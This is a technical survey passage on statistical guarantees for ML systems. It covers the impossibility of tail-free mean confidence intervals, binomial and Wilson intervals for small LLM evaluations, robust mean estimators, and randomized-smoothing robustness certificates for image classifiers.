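Without some restriction on the tails, no useful confidence interval for a mean exists. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, using the idea that a change too rare to show up in a sample can still move the mean. For example, adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss of 10¹² to any distribution of losses raises the mean by about 1,000. A sample of 1,000 will miss the new loss with probability 0.999999, and will then look exactly like a sample from the original distribution. Any method that gives a sensible interval for the original distribution will therefore almost always give a similar interval for the new one, which will miss the new mean. Making the added loss rarer and larger can move the mean arbitrarily far with an arbitrarily small chance of detection.

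*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) gives the formal version for any family of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member. If a method always produces a confidence interval for the mean with a finite lower end for even one member of the family, its coverage is arbitrarily close to zero for other members. By symmetry, the same is true of a finite upper end. The theorem also covers methods that decide during sampling when to stop, so testers can't avoid the problem by sampling until the data look convincing.

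The analyst has to know a specific number, such as a maximum loss or an upper limit on the variance. Assuming only that the variance is finite doesn't help, because it remains finite when one possible loss of 10¹² is added.

This matters for claims about average harm. Because harm is never negative, an analyst can still find a lower bound on the average from tests alone by counting every harm above some cap as equal to the cap. The capped average can't exceed the true one, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. But a safety case needs an upper bound, which tests alone can't provide. If a developer claims with 95% confidence that the average harm per use is below some amount, the claim must depend on an assumption about the largest possible harms, even if the developer doesn't state it. Sometimes the assumption is easy to defend. For example, a warehouse robot with no network connection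 probably can't harm anything beyond the warehouse and the people in it. It is much harder to name a maximum harm for a system that controls other software or gives advice to millions of people.

### How often and how badly

This problem doesn't affect failure frequency. If a tester records 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, the average is the failure rate. No value can exceed 1, so the tests can't have missed a rare, enormous value. If the tests are independent and share the same failure probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution exactly, however heavy the tails of the underlying errors. The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated from this distribution. At 95% confidence, it excludes a value of p only if that p would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. The zero-failure bound is the one-sided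 version for tests with no failures.

The average loss per use is the failure rate multiplied by the average loss per failure, and only the failure rate has a guaranteed error bar. Suppose a delivery vehicle has 20 accidents in 10,000 trips. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the accident rate is 0.12% to 0.31%, whatever the accidents cost. If the costs follow the Pareto distribution above, 37% of their mean comes from accidents that cost more than €7,400. On average, 20 accidents include one of these, but there is a 36% chance that they include none. The average cost in the sample would then typically be about €2,000, compared with a true mean of €3,000.

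An analyst can turn part of a severity question into a frequency question by choosing a threshold. For example, the rate of accidents costing more than €1 million has an exact binomial bound. But this bound doesn't limit how far the costs of those accidents exceed €1 million. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, depends on those amounts, so it has the same problem as the mean.

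Zeros and ones don't guarantee that the normal error bar works, however. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined how it performs in small evaluations of large language models. Questions that need expert authors are expensive, so many of these evaluations are short. One mathematics competition used as a benchmark has only 15 problems. If a model answers a fraction q of N questions correctly, the normal interval is

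q ± 1.96·√(q(1 − q)/N).

The usual confidence interval based on a normal approximation has zero width when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and shorter evaluations did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow. When every answer is right, every resample has the same perfect score, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

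They recommend either the Wilson interval, which adjusts the normal calculation for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform distribution over the accuracy. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the 95% intervals are:

| Method | Interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83.2% to 100% |
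| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary. Wilson is a good choice for comparing models, but a robustness certificate needs coverage that holds for every possible failure rate. Of the two, only Clopper-Pearson guarantees this, so its extra width is worth accepting for a certificate.

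The 92.5% figure is an average over all accuracies from 0 to 1, and the normal interval does much worse for reliable systems. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and a tester runs it 100 times. There is a 90% chance that the tester sees no failures, and the normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 10% of the time. Coverage would be just as poor with 10,000 tests of a system that fails once in 100,000 uses, because the expected number of failures is the same. Even a very large test set can be too small for the normal approximation if the expected number of failures is low.

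### Certificates that only count

Two sampling methods for certifying classifiers avoid assumptions about the shape of any distribution by reducing each test to a yes-or-no result. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, estimate how often a network keeps its label for an image under random changes such as rotation, blurring or colour shifts. A changed copy passes if every class probability moves by less than half the gap between the top two probabilities for the original image. If those two are 0.7 and 0.2, each probability must move by less than 0.25, so the top class stays above 0.45, every other class stays below 0.45, and the label can't change. The true pass rate is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the network keeps its label.

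RoMA fits a normal curve to the network's confidence scores, while PRoA only counts how many copies pass. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed pass rate from n copies is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ.

This formula requires the tester to fix n in advance. A tester who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good has many chances to catch a lucky streak. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that remains valid whenever the tester stops. Its margin of error is

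√((0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + b)/n),

where b depends on the confidence level. With 10,000 copies at 99% confidence, this margin is about 1.6 times as wide as the ordinary one, a modest price for being able to stop at any time.

Like Levy and Perl's upper bound, PRoA is poorly suited to rare failures because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 copies and no failures, its margin is more than 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence, compared with 0.046% for the zero-failure bound. Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantee as free of assumptions. It makes none about the network, but the analyst still has to choose a distribution for the changes to the image.

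Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, move from a single image to the whole data distribution. Their method draws independent inputs and records two numbers for each: the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. The developer then picks a confidence level κ and a distance ρ. A counterexample is an input with confidence of at least κ whose nearest change of label is closer than ρ. If the sample contains no counterexamples, the certificate is

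P(distance < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) < ε/p_min,

where p_min is a lower bound on the probability that an input has confidence of at least κ. With ε = 0.1% and p_min = 10%, fewer than 1% of the confident inputs are closer than ρ to a change of label.

The proof relies on an ε-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every region in a given family that has probability ε or more. Here the regions are simple corners of a two-dimensional plot of distance against confidence, so the necessary sample size depends on ε and the desired certainty, not on the number of pixels, classes or network parameters. One sample covers all values of κ and ρ at once, except confidence levels too rare in the sample to support a bound. The developer can therefore choose κ and ρ after seeing the results, which would invalidate an ordinary zero-failure bound. This requires a larger sample than the ordinary bound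 does, and the size grows slightly faster than 1/ε, so a target of 10⁻⁹ still takes billions of inputs.

Bosman and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to similar distances. Blohm and colleagues don't need a curve because they only count how many distances fall below ρ, but they do need the distances to be correct. An attack algorithm is faster than an exact verifier but may miss the nearest change of label and overestimate the distance. The certificate then covers only the weaknesses that the attack can find. The main theorem of Blohm and colleagues also assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution in use.

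### Better estimates of a heavy-tailed mean

Counting can't give an average cost or loss, but there are better ways to estimate a mean than the plain average. If the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the plain average is within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that this is close to the best possible guarantee for the plain average. His worst case is a quantity that is almost always zero. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it equals +31,623 or −31,623 with a total probability of one in a billion, so its variance is 1. The chance that 1,000 samples include one of these values is about one in a million, and one such value moves the average by 31.6, which is 1,000 times σ/√n.

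The median-of-means estimator limits the influence of such a value. To use it, an analyst

1. divides the sample into k = 8·ln(1/δ) equal blocks, rounding k up;
2. averages each block;
3. takes the median of the block averages.

By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ/√(n/k) of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half of the blocks are, and the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8). As Lugosi and Mendelson show, the error is therefore at most

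σ·√(32·ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶ there are 111 blocks. In Catoni's worst case, one huge value ruins one block and leaves the median at zero.

Catoni proposed a different estimator. The plain average is the number y for which the differences X_i − y add up to zero. Catoni instead finds the y for which the terms ψ(a(X_i − y)) add up to zero, where

ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(x) = −ψ(−x) for x < 0.

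For small x, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary values count nearly in full. But ψ(1,000) is only about 13. The scale a is close to √(2·ln(2/δ)/n)/σ, which leaves most values nearly unchanged. The error is then at most

σ·√(2·ln(2/δ)/(n − 2·ln(2/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case above, the huge value moves Catoni's estimate by about 0.1, compared with 31.6 for the plain average.

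The next table gives the guaranteed margins of error as multiples of σ/√n, for large n.

| Estimator | What the guarantee covers | 95% confidence | Confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Normal data | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Plain average | Any distribution with variance σ² | 4.5 | 1,000 |
| Median-of-means | Any distribution with variance σ² | 9.8 | 21 |
| Catoni | Any distribution with variance σ² | 2.7 | 5.4 |

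To guarantee an error below 0.1σ with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, an analyst would need 100 million samples with the plain average, about 44,000 with median-of-means and about 2,900 with Catoni's estimator. At 95% confidence, median-of-means has a weaker guarantee than the plain average, so an analyst has little reason to use it at that level. Very high confidence matters when a developer compares many versions of a system. To be 99.9% sure that the error bars for 1,000 versions all hold, the developer can require a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ for each.

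These margins are for the worst distribution with variance σ², and the plain average often does much better on real data. But Catoni's experiments suggest that his estimator also helps with less unusual distributions. On mixtures of two or three normal distributions, with samples of 100 to 2,000, it could make confidence intervals more than 25% narrower.

An analyst has to choose the confidence level before computing the estimate. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) proved that no single estimator achieves sub-Gaussian error margins at both moderate and very high confidence for every distribution with finite variance. An analyst who wants both may have to report two different estimates of the same mean.

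The larger drawback is that every one of these margins depends on σ. An analyst can compute the median-of-means without knowing σ but can't say how accurate it is. Catoni's estimator uses σ in the calculation itself. Catoni also gives a version that adapts to an unknown variance, but its margin is roughly twice as wide and can't be computed from the data. By the Bahadur-Savage theorem, any such margin needs some outside information. A known upper limit on the variance can replace σ², but this widens the margin. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), which uses these estimators to choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, assumes such a limit when it uses Catoni's.

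Another possibility is to assume a limit on the kurtosis, the average of (X − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution. With this limit, Catoni can estimate the variance from the data with a known margin of error. His rule of thumb is that 1,000 samples are enough for a kurtosis of up to 6, and that the sample size should grow in proportion to the kurtosis. But the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the example from the earlier calculations, has infinite kurtosis, so this doesn't work for it. For the Pareto costs, even the variance is infinite. Median-of-means still works for them if the analyst knows a bound on a moment of order below 1.5, but its error shrinks at nearly the same slow rate of n^(−1/3).

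The limit on σ has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the largest loss that one failure could cause. The sample's own standard deviation s is not a safe substitute for σ. In Catoni's worst case, 1,000 samples are nearly always all zero, so s is zero and the error bar has no width.

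## Randomized smoothing with Gaussian and other noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of an unknown σ because its randomness comes from noise that the defender adds. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used such noise to produce worst-case certificates for networks far too large for exact verifiers.

### From a majority vote to a radius

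The method replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g(x) is the label that f gives most often when the defender adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Nobody can compute this vote exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Make a small batch of noisy copies of x, usually 100, and take the most common label as a guess for g(x).
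2. Make a fresh batch, usually of 100,000 copies, and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound p on the label's true probability, at confidence 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues use α = 0.001.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations, that a normal variable stays below with probability p. If p is 1/2 or less, abstain.

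The second batch has to be fresh because the label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck.

With probability at least 1 − α, g then gives the same label at every point closer to x than R in Euclidean distance. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. The radius falls to 2.3σ if 99,000 copies agree and to 0.83σ if 80,000 agree. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies, all in agreement, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

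The proof starts from an attacker who moves the input by a vector δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that f gives the top label with probability at least p before the shift. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with that property that loses the most votes after the shift. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, this worst classifier gives a wrong label wherever the shifted noise is most likely relative to the original noise. For normal noise z, the likelihood ratio is

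exp((δ·z − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it still gives the top label with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No better radius is possible from p alone, because for any longer δ there is a classifier with the same p whose label changes.

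Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Best σ | Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack of length 1.0 could change ten pixels by 80 of the 255 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. The noise is also much larger than the attacks it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it moves an ImageNet picture a distance of about 194, while the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies is 1.9. Because the noise is so large, Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy pictures.

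### The defender supplies the normal distribution

The normal distribution in the proof of randomized smoothing is that of the noise, which the defender's own program draws. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz mistakenly describe the method as assuming normally distributed scores. The defender only counts the labels that the network gives to noisy copies of the input, so the distribution of the confidence scores does not affect the certificate. Cohen and colleagues write that their theorem "assumes nothing about f", and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the certificate as "a function of p alone".

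*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) describes randomized smoothing as a method that "explicitly assumes that the perturbation noise follows a Gaussian distribution". This is true of the noise the defender adds, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about the attacker's perturbation, which can be any vector shorter than R. The defender also controls independence. The noisy copies are i.i.d. because the program generates them that way, even if the original pictures were all taken on one street on one afternoon.

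RoMA uses a normal table to extrapolate from about a thousand scores to a region that none of them reached. Smoothing uses one to convert a probability, which the defender has bounded by counting, into a distance, and for normal noise this conversion is exact. The defender can therefore get very high confidence with only a small loss of radius. If the defender lowers α from one in a thousand to one in a billion and all 100,000 copies still agree, the radius shrinks only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. The one in a billion is the chance that unlucky noise makes the certificate wrong, not a failure rate on the road.

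Attempts to make smoothing faster can bring back an assumption about the data. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a second network to predict the vote. It turns the predictions into radii by conformal calibration, a method that uses past errors to bound future ones. This method requires new pictures to be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, an assumption the original certificate does not need.

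### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only changes whose Euclidean length is below R, and many harmless-looking changes are longer. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values. Brightening each by 3 levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice, is a change of length 4.6, longer than any change that 100,000 copies can certify at σ = 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) shows a stop sign with stickers that people can still read but networks get wrong. Stickers that changed 1,000 pixel values by 100 levels each would make a change of length 12.

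The certificate also doesn't show how often real inputs fall outside the ball. If dirt on a lens moves one picture in ten by more than R, the certificate holds for the other nine, but the defender can't learn that rate from the noisy copies. Estimating it takes data from the road, which brings back the problems of tails and dependence that the method itself avoids. *Position* (2025) makes the broader objection, in its full title, that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

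Users also have to deploy g, since the original network f gets no guarantee. A prediction from g is a vote over noisy copies, and Cohen and colleagues let the program abstain when the vote is close. With 100 copies per picture, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the program abstain much more often, which in a braking system may be as bad as a wrong answer.

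### How the shape of the noise sets the certificate

The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Any noise distribution gives a certificate through the same argument, and the likelihood ratio between the original and shifted noise determines the certificate's size. The best distribution depends on how the defender measures the size of an attack. Common measures are the ℓ1 size, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values; the ℓ2 size, which is the Euclidean length of the change; and the ℓ∞ size, which is the largest change to any single value. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that researchers have used discrete noise for attacks that change a limited number of pixels by any amount (ℓ0).

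Laplace noise, whose density for each pixel value is proportional to exp(−|z|/λ), gives a simple ℓ1 certificate. An attack of ℓ1 size r changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(r/λ). The wrong labels had a total probability of at most 1 − p, so after the attack they have at most (1 − p)·e^(r/λ). This is below 1/2 when

r < −λ ln(2(1 − p)).

Uniform noise between −a and a gives the ℓ1 radius 2a(p − 1/2), because a shift of r along one axis moves a share r/(2a) of the noise outside its original range. The radius cannot exceed a, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. The table compares the ℓ1 radii when all three kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1.

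| p | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | 6.28 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise is best for inputs where p is only just above 1/2, and Laplace noise is best for inputs where almost every noisy copy gets the same label. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved a general result for the first kind of input in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They showed that the best noise has level sets, the surfaces on which its density is constant, in the shape of a Wulff crystal, which physicists know as the lowest-energy shape of a crystal. This shape is a cube for ℓ1 attacks, as with uniform noise, and a sphere for ℓ2 attacks, as with Gaussian noise.

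The theorem covers only inputs near a tie, but Yang and colleagues' experiments agree with it. They trained networks at a range of noise levels and kept the best certified accuracy at each ℓ1 radius:

| ℓ1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
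| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

Noise with power-law tails and cubic level sets matched uniform noise after tuning but didn't beat it, so in these tests the shape of the level sets mattered more than the weight of the tails.

In *UniCR*, Hong, Wang and Hong (2022) found a different ranking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The noise on each pixel value has density proportional to exp(−|z/a|^β), which is Laplace at β = 1, Gaussian at β = 2 and nearly uniform when β is large. They scored each β by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For ℓ1 attacks, β = 0.75 scored best at 2.84, compared with 2.74 for Laplace, 2.26 for Gaussian and 1.89 for β = 5. They attribute this to p being nearly always high on MNIST, and high p is also where Laplace noise does best in the table of radii. Noise with β below 1 is heavy-tailed in Wierman's sense, but the heavy tail is harmless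 here because the defender knows its exact shape and the certificate accounts for it.

For ℓ2 attacks, however, noise with β of 0.5 or less scored almost zero. Its density has a very sharp spike at zero, so an attacker who moves every pixel by a tiny amount makes the shifted noise easy to distinguish from the original, even when the total Euclidean change is small.

### Alternatives to the Gaussian for ℓ2 attacks

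In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell at a distance of about σ√d from the centre, where d is the number of pixel values. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this hurts accuracy, because almost no copy resembles the original picture. They propose noise with density proportional to

‖z‖^(−k)·exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²)),

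which has the same spread of lengths as Gaussian noise in d − k dimensions. Increasing k pulls the shell inwards without narrowing it much, while reducing σ does both. The gains were small but consistent. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 23% to 25% on CIFAR-10 and from 37% to 39% on ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues tested a family that includes this one and found that it did about as well as the Gaussian but not better. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of noise, while Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reused networks that others had trained with a few fixed levels of Gaussian noise. With reused networks like these, an extra parameter can help just by allowing finer tuning.

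Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, give a mathematical reason to expect little benefit from changing the noise's tail. They replaced the exponent 2 in the Gaussian density with another number η, keeping the level sets spherical and the average squared length fixed. When d is large, the certified radius hardly depends on η and approaches Cohen and colleagues' formula. This happens because the certificate depends on the noise in the direction of the attack, which is nearly normal even when the full noise distribution is not, since a point drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere has a nearly normal coordinate in any one direction.

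Hong and colleagues found that noise with β = 2.25 beats Gaussian noise against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but by less than half a percent (2.208 versus 2.198). They report much larger gains on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 38.6% to 48.4%. Those gains come from tuning the noise separately for each image, which weakens the guarantee. A certificate around x covers the classifier that uses the noise chosen for x. If the defender tunes the noise again for the attacker's image, the classifier changes, and the certificate does not apply to that image without a further proof. Their radii are also numerical approximations. A search algorithm looks for the smallest attack that could succeed, and if it misses that attack, the reported radius is too large.

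Certified accuracies are also hard to compare between papers because training, noise levels and sample sizes differ. For Laplace noise at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 39%; Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report 30%; and Hong and colleagues report 17.2%. This spread is larger than most of the improvements that any of these groups attributes to a new distribution.

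### The limit in high dimensions

Smoothing works much less well against ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every pixel value by up to r and so reach a Euclidean length of r√d in an image with d pixel values. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, or with their own spherical family, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of r is exactly as hard as certifying an ℓ2 radius of r√d. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) and only two-thirds of a level on ImageNet.

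Three groups showed in 2020 that this is not a peculiarity of the Gaussian. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that for any p above 2, noise that certifies ℓp attacks must be large in each pixel. (In the name of a norm, p is a number that sets how it adds up changes, not a probability.) Kumar and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), derived upper limits on the ℓp radius for particular classes of noise. Yang and colleagues then covered all distributions, including noise that varies with the input. They call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

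- A sufficiently clear majority at one input guarantees at least a tie at every input within ε of it.
- For any two inputs at least 1 apart, there is some classifier whose votes still differ noticeably between them after smoothing.

For a fixed majority, every useful scheme has an ε of at most a constant times min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). As d grows, this limit shrinks like 1/√d for ℓ∞ but doesn't shrink for ℓ1 or ℓ2. Gaussian noise already reaches this rate for every p ≥ 1, so another distribution can improve the constant but not the dependence on d. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues improved the constant with noise that puts more weight in the directions where ℓ∞ attacks are longest. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 25% to 32% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8 pixel levels. On ImageNet, both their noise and Gaussian noise gave only trivial results.

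For ℓ∞, the second condition is more demanding than the "very mild" requirement Yang and colleagues call it. Two pictures that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at distance 1, and a useful image classifier has no need to separate them. A defender could give up on separating such pairs and use far more noise, since Cohen and colleagues observe that larger pictures stay recognizable under more noise. In practice, they don't tolerate enough noise for this to work. To certify 8 levels on ImageNet with p = 0.99, the defender would need σ = 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white, and accuracy is already down to 44% at σ = 1.

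### Using more than one probability

The theorem applies to certificates that use only p, the probability of the top label under the smoothing noise. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that this restriction, rather than smoothing itself, causes the problem. The standard certificate must hold for the worst classifier with the observed p, which is usually very different from the real one. In their example, the wrong label occupies a narrow cone with its tip at the input. In high dimensions such a cone contains almost none of the noise, even after an attack, so the smoothed classifier is safe. But the standard certificate for uniform noise on a ball can fall to nearly zero, because it uses no information about how sharply the boundary curves.

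They also looked for this problem in real networks. If the standard certificate for such noise is the best possible at some input, p must fall as the ball of noise grows. On CIFAR-10, p rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05. The standard certificate was therefore too cautious for those images, although the test doesn't show by how much.

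Their remedy is to keep one noise distribution for the votes and use several others only to gather information about f. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the deployed classifier stays the same. They prove that with enough distributions, the certificate gets arbitrarily close to the best possible one. But their construction covers the input space with a grid of small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with d. Even two cells per dimension would mean 2^3072 cells for a CIFAR-10 image. The result shows that the dimension limit isn't inherent to smoothing, but it doesn't give defenders a practical method unless they already know something about the decision boundary.

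*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) is a practical version that adds just one distribution. The worst classifier must then match the real one under both kinds of noise, which rules out many bad cases. Shu and colleagues explain that this can give ℓ2 radii that grow like √d, enough to cancel the loss for ℓ∞ attacks. This growth is guaranteed only if f is almost always right when the noise stays within a certain distance of the input, a concentration property that real networks often lack. Shu and colleagues also found that changing the exponent in the noise affects the results when two distributions are used. A smaller exponent is better if the concentration property holds, but a larger one is better for typical networks. The best choices raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4% over the original double-sampling method.

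The analysis can also use the network's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast its output can change. The worst classifier in Cohen and colleagues' proof jumps from the right label to a wrong one at a flat boundary. A network with a known Lipschitz constant can't jump, so *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) replaces the jump with a gradual slope. The resulting radius is never smaller and can be larger. However, the defender must know the network's Lipschitz constant, so the method no longer works on an arbitrary network.

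### Where software departs from the proof

The certificate holds only if the program follows the procedure in the proof, and small departures can invalidate it. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. In the paper's example, the input is a single number and the noise has σ = 1. The system discards every noisy value between −1 and 1 and labels the others by their sign. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of the noisy values fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so 57.6% of the remaining votes are for "negative".

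Putting 0.576 into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at zero, only 0.10 away. The formula fails because the share of discarded values also changes when the input moves. The repair is to count every draw, including the discarded ones. With separate probabilities for the top label and the runner-up, Cohen and colleagues' formula is

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With p_A = 0.184 and p_B = 0.136, the radius is 0.10, which is exactly right. The correction requires no extra runs of the network. Khilji and colleagues prove that the uncorrected formula is safe when the retained values form a fixed convex set, one with no gaps or dents. For arbitrary filters, the share of surviving votes alone can't guarantee any radius. They also examined a confidence filter released by other researchers and found pictures whose label changed inside the claimed radius.

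The proof assumes independent draws from an exact normal distribution, but a computer approximates them with a deterministic generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) treats the generator as a target, since an attacker who can influence it can undermine the certificate without changing the network or the image. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A defender who relies on the certificate has to check the generator and the rounding too, because the network's votes may show no sign of a problem when either is wrong.

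## Passing random inputs through a network

To find out how often rain, vibration or sensor faults make a network fail, an analyst has to assume something about their distribution and work out what it implies for the network's output. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, the defender chooses the noise and so knows its distribution.

Each layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If x is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, then Wx + b is also normal, with mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. The output of ReLU is not normal, because a normal value with mean zero becomes exactly zero half the time. After several layers the output distribution usually has no workable formula, so analysts either prove a bound on the probability of failure or approximate the distribution.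 Even a close approximation can't certify robustness on its own, because it may underestimate the probability of failure.

### Linear bounds on the margin

*PROVEN* starts from linear bounds that worst-case verifiers already compute. The margin is the score of the correct label minus that of a rival label. The verifier supplies a linear function a·x + d that never exceeds the margin on any image in which no pixel has changed by more than r. The rival label can't outscore the correct one when this function is positive, so the analyst needs only the distribution of a·x, a weighted sum of pixel values.

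Let m be the value of the linear function at the original image, and suppose it is positive. If the noise on each pixel is independent, symmetric and never larger than r, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(margin ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−m²/(2r²‖a‖²)),

where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

Most of the benefit comes from independence. In an image of 784 equally weighted pixels, an attacker who shifts every pixel the same way can lower the weighted sum by 28r‖a‖, while independent noise lowers it by more than 4.3r‖a‖ with probability at most 1 in 10,000. If a shadow darkens all the pixels together, the noise can lower the sum as much as the attacker can, and the bound no longer applies.

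The measured gains are smaller than this comparison suggests. The table gives the largest r that each method could certify, averaged over ten images, for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

| Network | Worst case | *PROVEN*, 99.99% probability | *PROVEN*, 5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

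Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% hardly increases r, because the linear bound now limits the result more than the noise does. As r grows, the linear function has to stay below the margin over a larger region, and m falls to zero. Beyond that point the method proves nothing, however mild the noise is. In deeper networks m reaches zero at a smaller r, because their linear bounds are looser.

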